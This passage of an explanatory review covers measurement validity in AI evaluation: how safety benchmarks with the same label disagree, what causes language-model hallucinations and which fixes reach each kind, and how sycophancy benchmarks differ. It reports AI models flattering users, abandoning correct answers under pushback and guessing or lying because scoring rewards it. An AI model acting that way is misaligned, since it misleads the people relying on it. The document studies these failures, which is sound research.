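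High agreement among test items can be a bad sign. Cronbach and Meehl warn that it supports validity only if the theory of the construct calls for it. The hypothetical team from earlier could make its sycophancy benchmark more consistent by deleting the 200 items on praise and criticism and keeping the 800 on pushback. Scores on the remaining items would agree more closely because the benchmark would no longer cover most of what the team had defined as sycophancy.

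So the sycophancy label may still be useful even if two tests of it correlate weakly. People may have good reason to group flattery with caving in, just as midwives have good reason to add a newborn's scores for heart rate and skin color. But if the label is formative, meaning that it is defined as the sum of its parts, success on one part is no evidence of success on another. A category-level claim then needs a result for each part and a decision about how much each should count. Researchers who call a label formative to explain why its tests disagree can't then treat it as a single cause when they announce a fix.

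It isn't always obvious which kind of label a word is. Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering results suggest that sycophancy has separate parts, while most of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed traced it mainly to training on human preferences. Both could be right, since the same training could produce all of the parts.

### Whether safety benchmarks with the same label agree

Desai and colleagues tested agreement among AI benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models whose size was public ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Seventeen of the benchmarks measured capabilities, which the researchers sorted into reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The other 39 measured safety, which they sorted into bias, refusal, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, privacy and unsafe behavior.

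Hallucination, sycophancy and deception were not among these headings. One multiple-choice sycophancy test came under unsafe behavior, along with a test of hazardous knowledge and another on advanced AI risks, and TruthfulQA came under knowledge. The results therefore show how far such labels can be trusted, but they don't directly test these three. Some sycophancy tests, however, are known to rank models in opposite orders.

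The researchers first dropped eight benchmarks, four because the best models scored barely higher than the middling ones, and four because scores depended on whether a model had formatted its answer correctly. In bAbI, one of the second four, models were told to reply with a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions was a route such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction got those questions wrong, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

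The researchers ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and −1 means they put them in the opposite order. Benchmarks with the same capability label agreed fairly consistently, but those with the same safety label did not, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A developer could therefore choose whichever of two models scored better on one bias benchmark and find that the other model scored better on a second.

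Overall rankings can hide differences between individual answers, so the researchers also used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each model *m* an ability *θ*ₘ and each question *i* a difficulty *b*ᵢ, and estimates the chance of a correct answer as:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ₘ − *b*ᵢ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model whose ability is one point higher has a 73% chance. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this formula twice, once giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability for each. They then used both versions to predict held-back answers. If the benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions.

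This analysis covered the 37 benchmarks with answers that were simply right or wrong. Modeling separate abilities raised the predictions' AUC by an average of 0.012 for pairs with the same capability label and 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label. Both gains are small. For comparison, the gain was 0.062 for a refusal benchmark and an over-refusal benchmark, where models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. It was 0.012 for an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark, so those two had more in common than the average pair of safety benchmarks with the same label.

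Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, in that those with different labels agreed about as well as those with the same label, except for summarization. A single ability predicted answers on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks almost as well as two, with a difference of 0.011. This looks like the jangle fallacy, since "reasoning" and "knowledge" may be two names for the same thing.

### What drives the scores instead

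Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks labelled as tests of reasoning, comprehension or refusal, and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. They distinguished three formats, which were multiple choice, free text that must match a reference answer, and free text judged by a language model. Format had about twice the weight of concept, 0.275 against 0.138. When they only separated benchmarks judged by a language model from all the others, format had a weight of 0.526, and a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

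This is the pattern that Campbell and Fiske found with words and pictures. For example, one multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with other refusal tests. Likewise, scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed much better than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks.

Some benchmarks may measure something other than what their label suggests. BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 stronger. BBQ was also the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in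 the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A gain in reasoning could therefore be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

Another bias test, from a collection called DecodingTrust, asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details that include race and gender. The model scores worse as the gap between its predictions for different groups widens. A model that knows more about real inequality may produce a wider gap, and scores on this test did tend to fall as scores on knowledge benchmarks rose. General ability may therefore help a model on BBQ and hurt it on this test, though both are presented as measures of bias. Tests of one construct should normally correlate, but Cronbach and Meehl describe an exception for cases like this, where a second property pulls the two scores in opposite directions.

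Desai and colleagues note that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, in which case low correlations would reflect the concept rather than poor test design. They grouped the benchmarks themselves, often under broad headings, because benchmark authors describe their aims unevenly. They did not remove the effect of general ability, which may dominate performance on many benchmarks. That could explain why reasoning and knowledge seem inseparable, but it is less likely to explain the disagreement among safety benchmarks, except in cases like the two bias tests.

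The problem doesn't seem to be limited to older models. When the researchers split the models at October 2024, the difference in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 for the older group and 0.38 for the newer one. Replacing their default judge model with another on four benchmarks changed little.

### The same answers under different scorers

The benchmarks in that study differed in both their questions and their scoring, so a disagreement between two of them could come from either. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated these effects using five benchmarks that test whether models comply with harmful requests, all with categories based on the usage policies of major AI providers. They scored the replies to each benchmark's prompts with all five benchmarks' scorers, which gave 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models, of which four were standard chat models, three had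 their refusals removed and six had been fine-tuned by others. Each model answered each prompt once, so all five scorers judged the same replies and any difference between their results came from the scoring.

The differences could be very large. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark counts nearly any reply that provides an answer as unsafe, and its own scorer marked 97.4% of the replies to its prompts as unsafe. The other four scorers marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same replies as unsafe. The lowest figure came from JailbreakBench, which requires specific harmful details before it counts a reply as unsafe.

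Across all conditions, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. The difference held for eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call it suggestive because their sample is small. The safest and least safe models kept stable rankings, but those in between did not. One model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 places depending on the combination.

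They then built a version of Campbell and Fiske's matrix, with kinds of harm as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. The middle column below shows how well different benchmarks agreed in ranking the models on the same kind of harm. The right-hand column shows how well rankings for different kinds of harm agreed within one benchmark.

| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
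|---|---|---|
| Fraud/deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

A label is informative when the middle number is higher, which is true of four of the ten categories. In three of those four, the margin is under 0.01. ("Fraud/deception" here means requests for help with deceiving people, not models that deceive their users.) A benchmark's privacy ranking of the models predicts its own rankings for unrelated harms better than it predicts another benchmark's privacy ranking.

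The high numbers in the top six rows also call for caution, because the sample includes models with their refusals removed. These models comply with almost any request, so including them probably makes different kinds of harm look more closely related than they would among ordinary chatbots. Campbell and Fiske warned of the reverse effect, in which a sample with too little variety makes correlations look weak.

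Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that benchmarks agree better on concrete harms because it is easier to settle what counts as unsafe. When they read the replies on which the scorers disagreed most, they found many borderline cases, such as general explanations of how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalized any substantive explanation, while others penalized only actionable instructions. The researchers treat the matrix as exploratory, partly because they matched categories by name, and two benchmarks may put different things under "privacy", which would be another case of the jingle fallacy. Their design also can't separate the effects of a scorer's judge model, instructions and threshold for "unsafe".

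### From agreement between tests to the effect of a fix

Correlations between tests across models help to show what a score means, but even a strong correlation would not show that a mitigation works on both tests. Suppose that larger models give up correct answers under pressure less often and also flatter less. Tests of the two behaviors would then rank models in the same order, but an instruction to stand by correct answers might not reduce flattery. A mitigation can also reduce two kinds of failure that are uncorrelated, as when a chatbot that looks everything up makes fewer factual errors of two kinds that are unrelated across models.

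Cronbach and Meehl discuss a comparable case, the coaching of pupils for mental tests. A test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching that raises a pupil's score also improves how the pupil thinks in school, but little if only the score rises. Similarly, when a mitigation such as fine-tuning reduces failures on pushback items but on nothing else the team calls sycophancy, the result shows both that the method is limited and that a score on pushback items is a poor measure of sycophancy as the team defined it.

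They also describe how evidence from some cases can support a claim about an untested one. The Strong Vocational Interest Blank, an interest questionnaire, gives a separate score for each occupation it covers. College students with high engineering scores were mostly working as engineers 19 years later. This is only weak evidence that the art or management scores predict careers as well, because interest in engineering may settle at an earlier age. But if researchers followed up thirty of the scores and all thirty predicted careers, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first.

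A team can justify a claim about untested subtypes of a failure if its method has worked on several other subtypes that differ in ways that might affect the result. For hallucination, these could include missing facts, false premises and departures from a source document. Success on five varieties of false premise would be much weaker evidence, because all five belong to one subtype.

A clear failure on one subtype counts against the broad claim even after many successes. The team may then narrow the category, for example from "sycophancy" to "sycophancy about factual questions", and this may well be right. But Cronbach and Meehl require new data whenever researchers redraw a construct in response to a bad result. The old results can't test the narrower category, because the team chose it to fit them.

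## Hallucination: which errors each fix reaches

A language model can give a false answer because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but failed to produce it. It can also contradict a document in its prompt, repeat a popular misconception, or guess because its training rewarded guessing. A single error may have more than one of these causes, but a fix aimed at one may do nothing about the others.

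### Facts the model never learned

Some facts are too rare for a model to learn reliably, such as the opening date of the small-town library in the earlier example. Kalai and colleagues proved that facts like this lead to errors after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Their proof links writing true statements to the easier task of recognizing them. Imagine a list of plausible statements, half of them true and half random errors, and count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then, approximately:

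share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of statements misclassified

The full version subtracts two terms, which are small when possible errors greatly outnumber truths and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Birthdays meet the first condition, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If nothing in the training data points to the right date, sorting the list by the model's probabilities misclassifies about half the statements, as random guessing would. Nearly all the dates the model produces are therefore false.

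The paper also gives a rough minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of the 100 birds a visitor has spotted belong to species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species.

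Rewording a question can't supply a date the model doesn't know. Developers can provide the date through retrieval or further training, or they can get the model to decline to answer. In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

### Facts the model holds but does not produce

A model may be able to complete the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at" with the name of the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band first played there. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study gave 13 models the text leading up to each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded, or stored in the model, if the model supplied it in more than half of its gradable replies. It counted the fact as known only if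 the model also passed that threshold on four ordinary questions, two of which ran in the reverse direction.

The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. These models had encoded obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 percentage points worse. Someone who saw only the wrong answers would probably conclude that the models had never encoded the obscure facts.

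For errors of this kind, rewording the question or letting the model reason may be enough. Retrieval might work too, but it would supply facts the model already has. The 95–98% figure also depends on where the facts came from. Developers usually train models on Wikipedia, so a model may lack far more of the facts in a town's archives or a company's records.

### Contradicting a supplied document

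Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot how much leave new staff get. The chatbot retrieves the staff handbook, which lists 20 days, and answers 25. The correct figure was already in the prompt, so supplying it again would not obviously help. This kind of error is one reason legal research tools built on retrieval can still misstate the cases they find.

An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt, while an extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. As an example of an intrinsic hallucination, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Web search would not help, because the word itself contains everything needed to answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably got it right by spelling out the word and checking each letter. Part of the difficulty is that models receive text in chunks,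 such as D/EEP/SEE/K, instead of single letters.

Another fix is to compare the reply with the document and reject any sentence the document doesn't support. This would catch the 25 days of leave. But if the handbook were out of date, a reply that repeated it would pass.

### Repeating common falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contrasts two errors by OpenAI's GPT-3. When asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, the model gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis. The first error shows that GPT-3 had not learned enough from its training text, while the second reproduces something people often write. Lin and colleagues call the second kind of error an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the text the model learned from.

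A model that predicts human text better should make fewer arithmetic errors but may repeat more misconceptions. TruthfulQA found that, in one family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. It therefore recommended fine-tuning models on goals other than imitating web text. Kalai and colleagues note that training after pretraining reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Retrieval can also help if its sources don't repeat the same misconception.

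### Guessing because tests reward it

The earlier comparison of a cautious model with one that guesses more often showed that guessing can earn a higher score on a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never gives the best expected score on any such benchmark, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

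They propose stating a penalty in the question itself. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the expected score from answering is 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.6 at 60%.

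A follow-up study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows why developers might not adopt a fix that works. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced correct answers, so all four would have scored lower on a leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy. When the researchers told models the scoring rule, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, overtook o4-mini, which answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong.

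Better scoring can get a model to answer "I don't know" instead of giving a false answer, but it can't supply a missing fact, and it won't stop the model from repeating a misconception with high confidence. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing useful still scores better by guessing than by abstaining. *AI Deception* attributes hallucinations in general to "capability deficits" and recommends better data, model designs and training. That advice suits errors caused by missing facts better than errors caused by guessing, since a model can abstain without becoming more capable.

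### Sorting errors by asking again

A wrong answer doesn't reveal its cause, so anyone choosing a fix needs a way to tell the causes apart. Kim and colleagues propose asking the question again in other ways. They vary the wording, the instructions and the decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. None of the variants adds a hint. If the original answer was wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

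- Semantic illusion: at least one variant produces the correct answer.
- Expressed uncertainty: no variant produces the correct answer, but the model admits uncertainty at least once.
- Confabulation: the model confidently gives a wrong answer every time.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The labels describe a particular model's behavior on a particular set of variants. A new variant can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because any correct answer the model has already given still counts. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on the share of facts the model can't access.

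The library date would be a confabulation, since every year the chatbot gave was wrong. Mistral-7B's error about the Java Trench would be a semantic illusion, because the model answered correctly without the extra instruction. The question about Edison's telephone patent is harder to classify. The chatbot could identify Bell as the patent holder, but "Who patented the telephone?" is not a paraphrase of the Edison question. The test also can't distinguish a missing fact from a misconception that the model repeats however the question is worded, since both would count as confabulations.

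The study tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from the SimpleQA and TriviaQA benchmarks, with no documents to consult. The full set of variants combined 30 paraphrases with several instructions and five decoding settings, but the labels largely settled after about ten paraphrases. Their agreement with the labels from the full set was then about 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues recommend that other researchers use about ten variants with little or no randomness and include a chart showing how the labels change as variants are added.

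### How the methods did on each kind of error

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, and asked the methods' developers to run the experiments. The methods received only the original questions, without the variants or the labels.

Methods based on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9% of the confabulations. This gap is much larger than the variation between methods, which had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points for each figure. It is also in the same direction as the result in *HACK*, where steering worked better when the model seemed to know the answer.

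Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations and were the only group to correct much more than 0%, though they corrected semantic illusions more often. Kim and colleagues suggest that success depends on whether the added material contains the fact the model is missing. The methods flagged all three kinds of error at similar rates, so they often supplied knowledge for errors that rewording the question could have fixed.

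The best signal also depended on the kind of error. Detectors that measure uncertainty from the model's wording were best at catching expressed uncertainty and worst at catching confabulations, which contain no hedging. Comparing several answers led to the most corrections of semantic illusions. Among the uncertainty signals, those from the model's internal activations were best at detecting confabulations.

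The uncertainty-based detectors still scored expressed uncertainty highest when the labels included replies to an instruction allowing "I don't know". Expressed uncertainty averaged 0.57, compared with 0.42 for both kinds of hallucination. The detectors also missed 50.4% of the remaining confabulations, which are errors the model asserted even when it was allowed to admit ignorance.

### How the mix sets the headline figure

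Without the instruction allowing "I don't know", 62% of the errors in the study were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. The table applies the correction rates for uncertainty-based methods to 1,000 flagged errors, first with this mix and then with the two largest shares swapped.

| Kind of error | Correction rate | Errors in the study's mix | Corrected | Errors in the swapped mix | Corrected |
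|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 29.5% | 620 | 183 | 360 | 106 |
| Confabulation | 3.9% | 360 | 14 | 620 | 24 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 197 | 1,000 | 130 |

The same methods would correct about 20% of flagged errors in one case and about 13% in the other. This is the weighting effect from the earlier formula, with measured rates. The calculation assumes that methods flag each kind of error equally often, which is roughly true of the two kinds that matter here, since the uncertainty-based detectors missed 34.2% of confabulations and 35.6% of semantic illusions.

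Changing the definition of hallucination can change the pooled correction rate even if every answer stays the same. When the labels include replies to the instruction allowing "I don't know", the mix is 64% semantic illusions, 4% confabulations and 32% expressed uncertainty. The correction rates are 30.4%, 2.2% and 0.4% respectively, so the pooled rate is still about 20%. If a developer excludes expressed uncertainty because it isn't hallucination, the rate rises to about 29%. The developer would have a good reason for the new definition, but the nine-point improvement would come entirely from removing errors that the methods almost never corrected.

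Most papers don't give readers enough information to do this calculation. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all about text-based models and with "hallucination" in the title. Hallucination means any factual error in 40% of them, a confident or plausible error in 35%, a departure from a source in 21%, and an inconsistency within a reply in 4%. Only 23% treat detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty.

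The audit examined 31 papers further to see whether they had tried simple fixes before adding knowledge. Of the original 91 papers, 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge. Most of these (11% of the 91) had not tested whether a different wording, instruction or decoding setting removed the errors.

The researchers also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them the new labels. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. Nineteen said it matters whether a model lacks knowledge or misapplies it. The sample is small and voluntary, but it suggests that many researchers pool these errors even though they think the differences matter.

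### Whether the labels hold up

One objection is that the study is circular. A confabulation is by definition an error that survives changes to the prompt, so it's no surprise that methods that adjust the prompt fail to fix it. Kim and colleagues reply that they used the prompt variants only to label errors, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases, such as those that change decoding or read internal activations.

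This rules out the most direct kind of circularity, but probably not all of it. If a model gets a question wrong under every wording and decoding setting, it is likely to stay wrong after another adjustment that adds no information. With a semantic illusion, the model has already answered correctly at least once, so simply asking again may account for some of the 29.5%. The methods that add outside knowledge are a better test, because the definition of a confabulation doesn't rule out the model using a fact it is given. These methods also corrected fewer confabulations, which suggests that the labels capture a real difference.

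Another objection is that one lucky guess can get a confabulation classified as a semantic illusion. Suppose the chatbot picks the library's opening date at random from 50 plausible years. The chance of at least one correct answer in *n* independent tries is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for ten tries, 33% for 20 and 45% for 30. The concern is realistic because, for half of its semantic illusions, Gemma answered no more than about 5 of the 30 paraphrases correctly, and Llama no more than about 4.

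Kim and colleagues point out that the paraphrases did not make the correct answer more likely on average, and that the share of confabulations turning into semantic illusions levels off between 18% and 24% as they add paraphrases. If luck were the main cause, the share should keep climbing, as it does in the library example. Luck could still explain some of the labels. Calderon and colleagues avoid most of this problem by requiring a majority of correct replies, a standard that the typical semantic illusion would fail.

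The labels can also be wrong in the other direction. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes earlier work in which models rated the correct answer above the alternatives but failed to produce it even after extensive sampling. The paper's own test gives the model the first fragment of the correct answer and checks whether it can supply the rest. The researchers also try the beginnings of wrong answers, to check that not just any fragment works. Some errors labeled confabulations may therefore involve facts the model has stored, so the confabulation rate is only an upper limit.

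It is also uncertain how far the results extend beyond two small models and short questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the limited range, but note that the gap in correction rates appeared in both models, with both sets of instructions and with every number of paraphrases tested. They found that the labels settled similarly in three other models, the largest being Gemma 3 27B.

Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that larger models would at least have a different mix of errors. If a model has stored nearly every fact in a test, most of its errors must be failures of recall. The pooled correction rate could then rise even if the method worked no better on either kind of error. Because the questions came without documents and had short answers, the study provides little evidence about chatbots that misread a handbook or write a page-long biography.

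### Semantic entropy and its title

One of the best-known detectors measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had models answer each question ten times. They grouped answers that implied each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same, and then calculated the entropy of the groups:

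*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If a chatbot gave four different opening years for the library in four tries, the entropy would be 2 bits, a strong warning. If it said all four times that Edison patented the telephone in 1876, the entropy would be 0 and the detector would miss the error.

The title refers to hallucinations, but the abstract limits the method to "a subset of hallucinations", namely arbitrary wrong answers, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The paper excludes consistent errors learned from bad data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. It also says that combining these mechanisms under the word "hallucination" is unhelpful.

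Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for the best alternative. This score covers wrong answers of any kind, including some that the method was not designed to catch, so Farquhar and colleagues consider it a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors. But as a measure of how well it detects hallucinations in general, 0.790 holds only for a similar mix of errors. The method would probably do worse on questions about popular misconceptions.

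Some later accounts of the method omit this limit. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, presents semantic entropy as a way to flag likely hallucinations and describes it as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". The review does recommend layers of safeguards, but its account of semantic entropy leaves out the errors the method doesn't cover. A model that had learned an outdated dose, for example, might give the same wrong answer ten times, and semantic entropy would not flag it.

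Even the narrower term "confabulation" is used inconsistently. Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary errors, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it similarly, for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that vary between tries. Kim and colleagues use it for answers that are wrong under every variant. In Farquhar and colleagues' main example, a model sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Under Kim and colleagues' newer labels, a wrong answer there would be a semantic illusion. The library date is a confabulation in both senses, because the answers vary and none of them is right. Yarin Gal co-wrote both the Farquhar and Kim papers, so even work from overlapping teams can't be compared by label alone.

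### TruthfulQA and steering

Lin and colleagues wrote TruthfulQA's 817 questions to bring out imitative falsehoods. They tested questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The best model they evaluated answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person.

To check that the questions measured imitation and not difficulty with odd phrasing, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each to make it an ordinary trivia or common-sense question. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the edited versions but worse on the originals. Paraphrasing the originals made little difference to the scores. These results support reading a low score as a sign of learned misconceptions, though Lin and colleagues say that some questions probably exploit other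 weaknesses.

The paper warns that a model with a high score may not be equally truthful on other tasks, although the researchers expected some transfer. The benchmark doesn't cover long texts, extended conversations or specialist fields. It also counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that said nothing else would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The researchers therefore also measured how informative the answers were. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative.

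Researchers nevertheless came to use TruthfulQA as a general measure of truthfulness, including in work on steering. In a prominent example, *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues used answers to TruthfulQA questions to find directions that separated true answers from false ones, then steered the model along them as it answered other questions from the benchmark. The abstract reports that this raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a small chat model, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

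That is strong evidence about imitative falsehoods but much weaker evidence about truthfulness in general, because both the directions and the test came from one benchmark. True answers in TruthfulQA often reject a popular belief, so a direction learned from them might partly represent skepticism toward familiar claims. Lin and colleagues designed the benchmark for models that had seen none of its questions, and suspected that a model given examples from it would look more truthful than it would be in real use. Li and colleagues also tested their method on other sets of factual questions, where the gains were much smaller.

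## Sycophancy: separate behaviors and the reach of each fix

Most definitions of hallucination at least involve a false or unsupported statement. Researchers disagree more widely about which behaviors count as sycophancy.

### What experts count as sycophancy

Ye and colleagues sorted the 70 papers in their review by what the model defers to and whether it does so openly. A model can defer to a user's position, such as a factual claim or an opinion, or it can flatter and reassure the user as a person. Either behavior is implicit when the model relies on tone, framing or omission, for example by listing only the evidence that favors the user's opinion. Two team members classified the papers independently and agreed 88.3% of the time. The table shows how many papers covered each behavior, with some papers counted more than once.

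| What the model defers to | Openly | Implicitly |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | 44 | 11 |
| Opinions and values | 30 | 16 |
| The user's abilities or character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's emotions | 11 | 5 |

The chatbot that agreed 91 is prime falls in the top row, and the one that called a flat poem stunning falls in the third.

The survey examined whether 106 experts, 47 of whom had written a paper in the review, agree on what counts as sycophancy. Nearly all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. They then rated 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Switching from a correct answer to an incorrect one after pushback got the highest average rating. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but deferential language averaged 0.21. In general, experts rated deference to a user's position as sycophantic whether it was open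 (1.13) or implicit (1.20). For behavior directed at the user as a person, the average fell from 1.15 for open forms to 0.14 for implicit ones.

Individual experts often departed from these averages. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that differences between the behaviors explained only about 18% of the variation in individual ratings. The rest came from differences between the experts, including how freely each of them used the top of the scale. Yet the reliability of the average rating was 0.960. Both figures can be true because individual quirks largely cancel out in an average. If one expert's ratings have reliability *r*, the average of *k* experts has a reliability of:

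*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.184, this gives 0.96 for 106 experts but only 0.40 for three. Another 106 experts would probably rank the 24 behaviors in almost the same order, even though any two of them might disagree about whether a deferential tone is sycophantic. Benchmarks usually reflect the judgment of a few people, so two teams of experts could easily write sycophancy tests that cover different things.

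### Why two tests put Gemini at opposite ends

Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one benchmark, SycEval, and the least sycophantic on another, ELEPHANT. They attribute the reversal to the benchmarks measuring different behaviors. That is probably the main reason, but the original papers show that the benchmarks also differed in how they scored responses and which models they tested.

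In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions, then challenged their answers. They call a change from a wrong answer to a right one "progressive" sycophancy and a change from right to wrong "regressive" sycophancy. The models showed one kind or the other in 58.19% of cases. Ye and colleagues' review instead describes progressive sycophancy as agreement with an incorrect rebuttal.

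Gemini had the highest total sycophancy rate, at 62.47%, but the lowest regressive rate, at 9.25%, so about 85% of its sycophantic changes were corrections. It would have ranked best of the three if only abandoning right answers counted. But part of its advantage may come from the mix of questions, because relatively few of its sycophantic cases were medical, and regressive changes were common in medicine.

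Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, measure what they call social sycophancy, meaning that a model protects the user's self-image too much. They divide it into four behaviors:

- Validation: the model affirms the user's feelings or perspective.
- Indirectness: it hedges instead of giving clear guidance.
- Framing: it accepts a questionable premise without challenging it.
- Moral sycophancy: it sides with whichever party to a conflict is asking.

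The benchmark includes 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 3,777 statements that contain a questionable assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". Another 1,591 posts describe conflicts, and readers sided with the poster in each. Each of these posts is paired with a version told from the other party's side. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the replies for the first three behaviors, and its judgments matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

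For the advice requests and the first set of Reddit posts, a model's score is its rate of a behavior minus the rate in human replies. A score of 0.50 means the model shows the behavior 50 percentage points more often than people do. The statements had no human replies, so Cheng and colleagues subtracted 0.5 instead.

On the advice requests, the 11 tested models validated the user in 72% of replies on average, compared with 22% for people. They avoided clear guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. On the paired posts, the models told both parties that they were not at fault 48% of the time.

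This study used Gemini 1.5 Flash, whereas SycEval used Gemini 1.5 Pro. The reversal therefore involves different Gemini models as well as different tests labeled as sycophancy.

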